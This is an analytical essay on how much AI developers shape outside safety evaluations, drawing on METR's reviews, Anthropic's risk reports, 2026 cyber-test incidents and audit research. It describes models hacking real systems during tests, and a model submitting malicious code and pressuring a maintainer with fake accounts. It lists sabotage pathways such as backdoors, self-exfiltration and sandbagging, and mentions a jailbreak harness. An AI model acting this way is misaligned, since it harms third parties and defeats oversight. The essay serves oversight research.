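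Another difficulty is that developers sometimes supply the requests used to test their safeguards. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack that got the model to give forbidden hacking help on the malicious requests OpenAI had provided. They used Codex to build a harness that applied the attack automatically. This is a strong result because the attack worked on requests the developer itself had supplied. If no attack had worked, the result would have been weaker evidence of safety, because it would have covered only the requests OpenAI had thought to include.

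### Reviewing a test that the developer ran

With gpt-oss, OpenAI controlled the whole setup, and outsiders reviewed only its methods and results.

The experiments imitated a skilled attacker with a large budget. Wallace and colleagues first removed gpt-oss's refusals. They then trained it to search the web, answer biology questions, and find errors that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles. They compared the results mainly with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High", the level at which a model could help novices create known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

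METR (2025) published a summary of its part in the review that October. OpenAI had limited the scope to recommendations that concerned additional tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with obtainable data. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. It received a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on an older model, o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after the reviewers had commented.

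METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It counted these as implemented:

| Subject | All recommendations | Highly urgent ones |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's abilities | 5 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 0 of 1 | None made |
| Other information | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 8 of 17 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI's own count was nine. The difference may be the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR classified as partially addressed.

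Some of the changes were substantial. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not passed the expert level. A flaw in that test could therefore affect whether OpenAI classified a model as High. METR asked for further checks on it, and OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated scores and reran all the models. OpenAI also added the protocols with planted errors to the training data, published how often the model refused, and stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have.

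OpenAI did not fully adopt one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. It first replied that it decides by a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that "internal pre-registered thresholds" existed for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. The reviewers had helped to improve the measurement without learning what score would have counted as dangerous.

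OpenAI's restrictions probably affected the outcome too. A limit of 14 business days favors adjusting existing experiments over running new ones, and OpenAI adopted only two of the six additional tests. An earlier version of its guidelines had invited suggestions about safeguards. METR made one, which was low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it.

Readers can't fully trace what the review changed. METR had originally compared OpenAI's early draft with the published paper when discussing the criteria for High. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference to the draft because the company considers drafts confidential. METR reported that this was the only material edit and that its conclusions stayed the same.

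The review was still worth doing because it led to better experiments within weeks and at little cost. OpenAI also made some cautious choices. For example, it did not give rival open models the same malicious training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

But like other reviewers who work from documents, METR had little chance of finding a software error. An error that weakened the malicious training would have lowered gpt-oss's scores and made it look safer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, provided a partial check by running four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3. That helps rule out mistakes in OpenAI's own tests, but it would not have revealed a fault in the training, because OpenAI had trained the model that SecureBio tested. Outsiders with enough computing power can now repeat the whole exercise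 on the released model, though too late to influence the release.

### When an outside firm builds the test

A series of accidents in cybersecurity tests in 2026 showed that taking control of the test setup away from the developer isn't enough.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, the commercial testing firm, had built the environments, and the models' instructions described them as simulations. But some of the machines were connected to the internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into real companies' systems. In the worst of the first three cases that Anthropic disclosed, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

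It is hard to say who ran these tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls them Anthropic's own evaluations that outside partners create and help run. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes them as evaluations that Irregular runs for its customers, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Irregular built the environment, and Anthropic wrote the prompt, which told Claude that it had no internet access.

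No one seems to have properly checked that this was true, and each company apparently assumed that the other had dealt with it. According to Anthropic, neither company knew about the open connection, and carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped to reveal it sooner. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had largely relied on one layer of defense, the environment's configuration.

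The earliest incident Anthropic has found dates from January. Nobody noticed it until late July, when Anthropic searched its transcripts after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The OpenAI incident was a different kind of failure, in which the models escaped from a sealed environment through an unknown software flaw. Anthropic identified its first three incidents within about a day of starting to look.

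Trying to open an outside web page from one of the machines would probably have exposed the problem in a minute. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so reading a sample of transcripts would not have been a good way to find it.

Other parts of the setup made the accidents more likely. Irregular had given a fictional company a name that, despite a background check, matched a real but little-known web domain. Anthropic's prompt did not limit where Claude could search for the flag. The two companies' accounts still don't fully match, since Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario and Anthropic reports a different scenario for each of its first three incidents.

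The faulty setup also made the results hard to interpret. In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on operations, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and changed its mind. It now thinks the models tended to explain away signs that the internet was real, and were reckless in pursuing the task. When it recreated one of the exercises in an actual simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

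Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misbehavior this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. The accidents revealed the behavior because the setup differed from what both companies had intended. A setup can match its specification and still miss a danger if the specification omits the conditions in which the danger appears.

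Using one outside firm caused another problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular confirmed the breaches at all four developers were the same issue. For weeks, the public had heard about what looked like separate failures by different models. Constantin points out that a single misconfigured environment is mostly a supplier-management problem. Irregular told the developers in late July but published its own account only after all the relevant customers had commented, "out of respect for their respective processes". An evaluator's independence is limited if it waits for its clients before explaining its own mistake.

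In a test in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. It controlled the test setup but misjudged what the model would do with internet access.

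Anthropic also failed to check the isolation, so these cases don't show that developers would run such tests more safely. They suggest that who owns a setup matters less than whether someone is responsible for comparing it with its written specification before the test begins. Irregular now plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions and agree on them with its customers. Anthropic asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that the task has a solution. It also wants prompts to include the instruction "You should not access the internet" instead of a statement that the model has no access, because the instruction still applies if the isolation fails.

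Anthropic's rules for giving outside evaluators' tests of unreleased models internet access are sensible, but they give the developer more influence over those tests. Evaluators who want this access now have to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably stop a model that leaves its permitted scope, and Anthropic wants monitors to end any run in which it does. This protects other people's computers, but it also means that an evaluator who wants to study what a model does after finding an open connection may need Anthropic's consent. A developer's claim to decide what keeps the public safe during a test is good, and much stronger than its claim to decide which behavior the test may look for.

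### Facebook's feed during the 2020 election

Outside researchers can design a study and control what they publish without controlling the conditions they measure. Before the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) invited academics to work with its staff to study its effects on politics. In one experiment, some users saw posts in chronological order for three months, while others kept the usual feed, ranked by an algorithm. The chronological feed had no significant effect on political polarization, according to results published in *Science* in 2023.

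The academics had more protection than most AI evaluators do. They took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the content of the papers. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project from outside. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous but did not think the collaboration should be a model for later ones. Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew what data existed, so the academics depended on the company even to know which questions they could ask.

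A year later, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to reduce the spread of misinformation, and that some of them were in force during the experiment. Users who kept the usual feed were therefore seeing less misinformation than they normally would. The experiment may still be a fair comparison of the two feeds as they were that autumn, but it is much weaker evidence about the algorithm Facebook ran in ordinary times, which is what most readers wanted to know about.

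The researchers needed a dated record of every change to the ranking during the experiment. Registering their plan in advance could not have prevented the problem, because they followed the plan and the company changed the product. AI auditors need the same kind of record when a developer can update a model or its safeguards during a test. They need to ask for it before the test starts, because afterwards the developer may no longer have the version they tested.

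## Threat models that developers write

Even a well-run test measures only the dangers that somebody thought to include in the threat model. The AI developer often writes the threat model, and an outside reviewer then starts from the developer's list.

Anthropic's risk reports are a well-documented example. METR lists five reviews of them between October 2025 and November 2026. With the last review, METR also published an assessment in which it answered a question it had set itself, so outsiders can compare the two approaches.

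### Nine pathways to sabotage

Anthropic wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) as practice for a requirement in its own safety policy. For sufficiently capable models, the policy requires the company to document the most immediate and relevant risks from misaligned models and how it has made them acceptable, but Anthropic decides which risks are the most relevant.

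Anthropic (2025) chose nine pathways by which a model could set up the conditions for a later catastrophe:

1. doing deliberately poor work across safety research in general
2. sabotaging particular pieces of safety research
3. hiding backdoors in code to help future misaligned models
4. poisoning the training data of future models
5. leaking information in order to sabotage the developer
6. copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
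7. running inside the company for a long time without authorization
8. sabotaging research at other large AI developers
9. sabotaging decisions in major governments

It also gave three general reasons to think that Claude Opus 4 would not do much harm by any of these routes. The model was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

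In its claim-by-claim review, METR agreed that each of the nine pathways contributed little risk. For the second and fourth pathways, it wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the complexity of the sabotage required. METR pointed out that existing models might be able to damage safety research or poison training data if a company took no precautions.

One row of METR's tables covers Anthropic's claim that if each of the nine pathways contributed little expected catastrophic risk, the overall risk of sabotage was low. METR agreed, and rated both the reasoning and the information as sufficient. The claim depends partly on how small the nine risks are, since nine independent 0.5% chances of disaster would add up to about 4.4%. It also assumes that no important pathway is missing, which studying the nine more closely cannot confirm. METR's review does not discuss what a tenth might be.

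METR's agreement was probably still reasonable for Opus 4, because Anthropic's general reasons also apply to routes outside the nine listed. A model that often fails at tasks longer than tens of minutes is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by any route. But this protection weakens as models improve, and a capable model could do harm by any route that the list omits.

METR noticed a gap within the first two pathways. Anthropic had concentrated on how a model might spoil the execution of safety research, for example by slowing down an experiment or writing code that doesn't work. METR thought that steering the research deserved similar attention. Suppose a team asks a model which of six ideas to pursue and the model deliberately recommends the weakest. The team could then run every experiment perfectly and still waste a year. Testing whether the model plants flaws in code wouldn't reveal this,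 and bad advice is harder to catch than bad code because it looks like ordinary poor judgment. METR classed the gap as minor, meaning it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion.

METR also disputed Anthropic's assumption that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak. Anthropic had argued that it would use a weak-seeming model less, giving the model fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR replied that a model might still pretend to be weak to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. If Anthropic was wrong, low scores on its capability tests would be less reassuring than they looked.

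When METR released the review, it wrote that it also wanted outsiders to make their own assessments, possibly with different threat models. It warned that its current practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

Bowman and colleagues wrote that the drafting and the work with two review teams, one from METR and one internal, led them to revise Anthropic's threat models substantially. They did not say which changes METR prompted, and they did not accept every concern.

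The list has also changed since then. Anthropic's February 2026 report has eight numbered pathways and a short section on others, and it no longer numbers leaks intended to sabotage the developer as a separate pathway. This may be a sensible simplification, but the overall rating was "very low" in both reports, so a reader who compared only the ratings would not notice that they were based on different lists.

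### Speed and full automation

The February report had four threat models: sabotage by AI models, automated research, production of known chemical or biological weapons, and production of novel ones. Under automated research, Anthropic described AI that "rapidly accelerates progress in technical fields". This could upset the balance of power within and between countries if people controlled the AI, and could be catastrophic if the AI had dangerous goals of its own.

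The danger in this description is speed, but Anthropic rated the risk as very low mainly because it judged that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate the work that research requires. A company whose researchers all work much faster with AI may pull far ahead of its rivals without fully automating anything.

This was one reason METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its rating. METR could identify the gap because Anthropic had written down its threat model in enough detail for a reader to compare the harm it described with the report's evidence.

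METR's other main objection was that the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees about how they used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions offered too few gradations, and their framing may have affected the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer.

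Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, which made little difference to the statistics. If all 16 employees had said no and were a random sample, up to 17% of their colleagues could still have said yes (at 95% confidence). With 15 answers, the figure is 18%. The small sample was a much bigger problem than the miscount, and the mismatch between speed and full automation was bigger still, because a larger survey would not have fixed it.

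METR kept the objection about acceleration in the second version of its review, which allowed for Anthropic's expected corrections. A company can quickly correct a miscounted answer, but it has to collect new evidence to answer a different question, and a reviewer of a finished report can't easily demand that evidence.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. The lack of such reports is good evidence against full automation, since many people outside Anthropic had used the model by then. It is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic's own researchers were speeding up. METR also agreed only with the conclusion as Anthropic had worded it, which concerned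 the risk of a catastrophe from a model "automating R&D in any domain".

### METR asks its own question

By August, Anthropic was using a threshold explicitly about speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes it from the July version of the company's safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, its models' overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research, not to other inputs such as more computing power.

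The public version of the August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed less certainty. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used numbers from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

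Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but it covered only whether a threshold had been crossed. Companies at 1.1 and 1.97 would both say "not yet", although the second may be only weeks from crossing it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's own assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

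METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

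| | Review of the February report (May 2026) | Review of the August report (November 2026) | METR's own assessment (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the question** | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR |
| **Question** | Is the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research very low? | Is the risk low, and has Anthropic crossed its threshold? | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? |
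| **What it covers** | Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Models as of July 15 | Progress up to October |
| **Access** | The report and some non-public material | The private report and extensive non-public data | Eleven weeks of work with internal data and staff |
| **Answer** | Yes, but the report does not show it | The risk is low; the threshold has plausibly been crossed | About twice the earlier pace, mostly because of AI |

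The question wasn't the only thing that changed between May and November, so the contrast is weaker evidence than it seems that auditors should choose their own questions. In May, METR was judging a February report on an older model, and by October AI was contributing more to research. METR also had far more access the second time. If it had asked the same question in May without Anthropic's internal data, it could have received no useful answer.

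The two November documents make a fairer comparison, because METR wrote both during the same engagement and published them on the same day, though they cover different dates. The review states whether METR agrees with Anthropic's verdict. The assessment adds an estimate with a range, a judgment about the cause, and a baseline for measuring later changes. METR's overall view of the danger in July stayed close to Anthropic's, so the public benefited from METR asking its own question mainly by getting better information about how quickly the situation was changing.

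Access to unreleased models also affected the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could explain the data as steady progress with a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. Adding the internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and, in Mowshowitz's view, makes that explanation untenable. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased the result.

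Anthropic still influenced the assessment in other ways. An auditor who writes the question may have to rely on the developer's measure to answer it, and the main published measurement here uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that progress on that index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

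METR had stronger evidence than this, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Cotra says that METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause of the continuing acceleration were among the redacted material. Mowshowitz says the same of its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore know METR's answer to its question but have to assess it mainly from the index.

Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, shows how much depends on which quantity a threat model names. Progress in AI comes from better methods and from more computing power, so if AI doubles overall progress through better methods alone, those methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

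rate of discovery = √(labor × experimental computing power)

If computing power stays the same, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly guesses that AI must now be multiplying researchers' labor by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve. A threshold of doubling researchers' labor would therefore have been crossed long ago, while a threshold of full automation might still seem distant.

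Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its actual threshold. That same week, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

### Whether a short list is enough

The three main threat models in the August report are misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't present them as a complete list of what could go wrong with AI, but it does argue in the misalignment section that its list of pathways is good enough.

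That section divides the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned models into three parts:

total harm = harm by the eight listed pathways + harm by other pathways + harm from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose

Most of the section argues that the first part is small. "Claim 7: Threat modeling is sufficient" covers the second. Going by the contents list of Anthropic's report, Claim 7 takes up about two pages, while the claim that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly takes up about nine. The argument for Claim 7 is largely that Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and found these pathways. The section also lists four limitations, one of which is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. None of their headings mentions that the list of pathways may be incomplete.

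Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with Claim 7. He argues that if a developer lists eight dangers and explains how it has dealt with each, this is little evidence about other dangers unless the eight work like a held-out test set. A held-out test set is a group of examples the developer keeps out of training, so a good score on them suggests the model will also do well on new ones. Anthropic designed its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind, so success against them is weak evidence that the safeguards would work against other pathways.

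Anthropic's sabotage threat model also became narrower between the two reports. The February version included inadvertent harm by a model and mentioned "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". According to Mowshowitz, the August version covers intentional harm and explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. He thinks events at OpenAI have shown why this is too narrow. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but he considers most of what went wrong there incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. A reviewer who asked only whether a model meant to cause harm could miss much of that.

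A developer that writes its own threat models can also rewrite its thresholds. The Next Web reported that Anthropic changed two of them in the August report. Mowshowitz had no serious objection to the new threshold for automated research but worried about the one for novel biological weapons, which now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. Some changes will be improvements, since early thresholds were often crude. An auditor should still publish the old wording beside the new and say whether the company would have crossed the old threshold.

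The case for leaving out cyberattacks depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In its February report, Anthropic used "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilization of global systems, and few cyberattacks would qualify. The misalignment pathways also cover some hacking, since a model would probably have to get past security controls to copy itself outside the company.

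This is a reasonable way to choose priorities, but a poor guide to everything outsiders might want checked. None of the break-ins during Claude's cybersecurity tests came close to a catastrophe as Anthropic defines it, but the affected companies would presumably have wanted an auditor to consider the risk of break-ins. Mowshowitz thinks a developer has to deal with cyberattacks in practice anyway.

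Defenders of a short list can reasonably reply that nobody can audit for every conceivable harm. Given a specific pathway to harm, an auditor can ask what a model would have to do, which safeguards should prevent it and what evidence would show that they had failed. METR could criticize the neglect of steering because Anthropic had specified how it expected sabotage of safety research to happen. Mowshowitz agrees that concrete threat models are useful and even necessary, but objects to treating low risk from the listed threats as proof of low risk overall.

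An auditor could make Claim 7 more convincing by writing a few pathways of its own and keeping them secret until the developer has described its safeguards. In the example of the coding agent, the auditor might write three. If the safeguards would fail against half of all unlisted pathways, they would have a one in eight chance of holding against three chosen at random. Real auditors don't choose at random, and they share many assumptions with the developers they audit, so this calculation overstates how much three tests can prove. The tests would still be better evidence than the developer's confidence in its list.

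Someone also has to request such work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a role in the company's governance, can request an external review of a risk report. According to Mowshowitz, it had not requested one for the August report. METR reviewed the report's sections on misalignment and automated research, but neither review was meant to determine which threat models the report should have contained.

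### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers have assessed the hazards of their own products for much longer than AI developers have, mostly with very good results. The Boeing 737 MAX was an exception. Two of them crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some maneuvers. MCAS compensated by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

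Boeing's hazard assessment, which served as the threat model for MCAS, included the possibility that the system would activate when it shouldn't. Boeing rated the consequences in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating relied on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem, as they had been trained to do when the tail moved on its own.

This assumption allowed the design to rely on a single sensor. Under American rules, no single failure may lead to a catastrophic outcome, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out that design, but a "major" rating permitted it. Anyone who later checked the design against the rating would have found nothing wrong. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines and that, given those assumptions, the single sensor had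 met all the certification requirements.

The assumption also affected the tests, which showed how pilots would respond to the hazard as Boeing had described it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail but had not simulated the sensor failure. A failed sensor also makes the control column shake and sets off warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews in the real emergencies had to work out what was happening amid several alarms.

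The first version of the system was intended for rare high-speed maneuvers and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing kept the "major" rating for a later version that also worked at low speeds and could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, could have challenged the rating. But it had delegated much of the work of approving MCAS to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The panel also found that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. In 2020 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA's flight-test staff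 knew about the more powerful version, but key certification engineers did not.

The official inquiries differed in how much they blamed Boeing for concealment. The Indonesian report focused on mistaken assumptions and on errors by the airline, the crew and a repair shop. The House of Representatives' transportation committee was much harsher in its final report of September 2020. It found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In 2021 the company also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about how MCAS worked.

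More honesty would therefore have helped, but might not have been enough, because the engineers who made the original assumption seem to have believed it. The FAA needed to test the assumption about pilots for itself, or at least to know how much of the design depended on it. In 2025, METR similarly asked Anthropic to spell out which pieces of evidence would change its conclusion if they proved wrong.

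After the first crash, the FAA did ask its own question, which was how many more crashes there would be if nobody fixed MCAS. It estimated about 15 over the life of the fleet. As with METR's assessment of Anthropic, the circumstances had changed along with the question, since the FAA now had a crash to explain. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came about three months later.

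In December 2020, Congress barred the FAA from delegating certification findings on an aircraft's critical design features until the agency has reviewed and validated the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave.

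## What experiments show about auditors and their clients

The FAA might have missed the danger in MCAS even if it had written the hazard assessment itself. A single disaster can't show how much a company's account of its product changes an inspector's judgment. Experiments can measure this better, because researchers can give similar auditors the same problem and vary only what the client has told them or whom they work for. The participants in the experiments below were accountants, fingerprint examiners, pollution auditors, students and paid members of the public. None were AI evaluators, so the results apply only partly to AI evaluation.

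### Independence and audit quality

Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. Auditors are independent in fact if they reach the conclusion that the evidence supports, whatever the client wants. They are independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would have no good reason to doubt that they do. An evaluator who shares a building with a developer's staff may judge the developer's models fairly and still lack independence in appearance. Another evaluator may have no visible ties to the developer but be reluctant to embarrass people they admire. Rules mostly deal with appearance, because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind.

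The usual definition of audit quality comes from the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined it as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. The chance that both happen is a product:

audit quality = chance of finding a problem × chance of reporting it once found

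Audit quality here is the share of problems an auditor finds and reports, so an auditor who finds 90% of problems and reports 90% of those has a quality of 81%. Skill and effort mostly affect the chance of finding a problem, while independence mostly affects the chance of reporting it.

The definition is broad enough to include problems that the auditor misses by looking in the wrong place, but for AI audits it helps to separate these out. Framing then becomes a step that comes before the other two:

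audit quality = chance that the audit covers the problem × chance of finding it if covered × chance of reporting it once found

If the agreed system description, test setup and threat model leave out half of the problems, the same auditor's quality falls to about 40%. Perfect testing and complete honesty would raise it only to 50%. These figures are slightly too low, since auditors sometimes happen to find problems outside their scope, but hiring more skilled or more honest testers still can't make up for a scope that is too narrow.

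Clients influence this step in ordinary audits too. A study summarized by Queen's University in Canada found that, before the engagement begins, employees who deal with auditors on their company's behalf filter the information the auditors will see. They felt entitled to do so because they had authority within the company and knew more than the auditors.

### Seeing the client's answer first

Large American companies have to assess their own internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors in the accounts. Management rates the severity of each weakness it finds, and the auditor then has to reach a separate judgment. Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008), in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, tested whether knowing management's rating changed auditors' first assessment of a weakness.

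Management's rating did influence the auditors, apparently without their intending it. The experiment's design allowed the researchers to rule out the possibility that auditors were deliberately giving the rating some weight as evidence, which would have been reasonable. They attributed the effect to the "curse of knowledge", people's inability to ignore something they already know. The effect shrank when auditors had to evaluate and write down how likely the weakness was to affect the accounts and how much it could affect them. Auditors can therefore know management's view and still judge fairly well, provided they have to work through the problem themselves.

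Researchers who examined 44 audits of American public companies in 2004 and 2005 found that management often understated the severity of weaknesses, so its influence can do harm. The auditors had found more than 70% of the around 4,000 weaknesses that they and the companies identified. If they had checked only the weaknesses on management's list, they would have missed most of the total, which is a larger loss than a few lenient ratings would cause.

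A developer's risk report resembles management's assessment because it both lists the dangers and rates them. METR's reviewers read Anthropic's verdict of "very low" risk before they wrote their own, and a reviewer can't forget a verdict after seeing it. METR still found the February 2026 report's argument inadequate, so the effect of seeing the verdict first is not overwhelming.

Experience may make auditors less prone to the curse of knowledge. Reeve, Holmes and colleagues (2001), in *Debiasing the curse of knowledge and audit judgement*, gave an internal control task to auditors at the Sydney office of one of the six largest accounting firms, and found that relevant experience reduced the effect. The study concerned knowledge of how things had turned out, not of a client's opinion, so it is only indirect evidence about clients. AI evaluators also have much less experience to draw on, because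 their field is new.

Even experienced auditors often start from the client's work. Some items in a company's accounts are estimates, such as the value of an asset that nobody trades. American auditing standards let the auditor test management's estimate, produce a separate one, or look at later events that show whether the estimate was right. For *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about their practice and found that they overwhelmingly chose to test the details of management's estimate.

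The auditors checked estimates piece by piece. An auditor might check the interest rate, the sales forecast and the arithmetic, but never ask whether the whole estimate made sense. The auditors described problems that fit this pattern. They sometimes failed to notice that an estimate conflicted with other information inside the company or with conditions outside it. They also relied too much on specialists to identify and challenge the most important assumptions.

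Griffith and colleagues attributed this to auditing standards and firm policies that emphasize checking management's model, and to the split of relevant knowledge between auditors and specialists, rather than to laziness or fear of the client. Regulators' inspections reinforce the habit. The interviews show that a profession can come to treat the client's framework as the natural starting point even when its rules allow alternatives, though they can't show how many bad estimates got through as a result.

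METR's claim-by-claim review of Anthropic's nine sabotage pathways was open to the same weakness, although METR also raised points beyond the individual claims.

Auditors can also learn to think differently about estimates. Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015), in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, found that an intervention made auditors better at identifying unreasonable estimates. The auditors noticed and considered more of the contradictory information scattered through the audit, rather than simply working harder.

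If seeing the client's answer first biases auditors, they should judge better when they form their own view before looking at it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) with 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases for which accounting rules gave no clear solution. Some first saw the company's accounting and said whether they would accept it, then said what the right accounting would be. The others answered these questions in the opposite order.

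The order made no detectable difference. This suggests that having auditors write down their own view first may not be enough to protect them, which seems hard to reconcile with the result on control weaknesses. However, the two questions came close together on a questionnaire, and every auditor had the same facts, so the company in the case could not hide a subsidiary or forget to mention a team. The result therefore applies to auditors who see a client's conclusion, but not to those who depend on the client's description.

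### Working for the client

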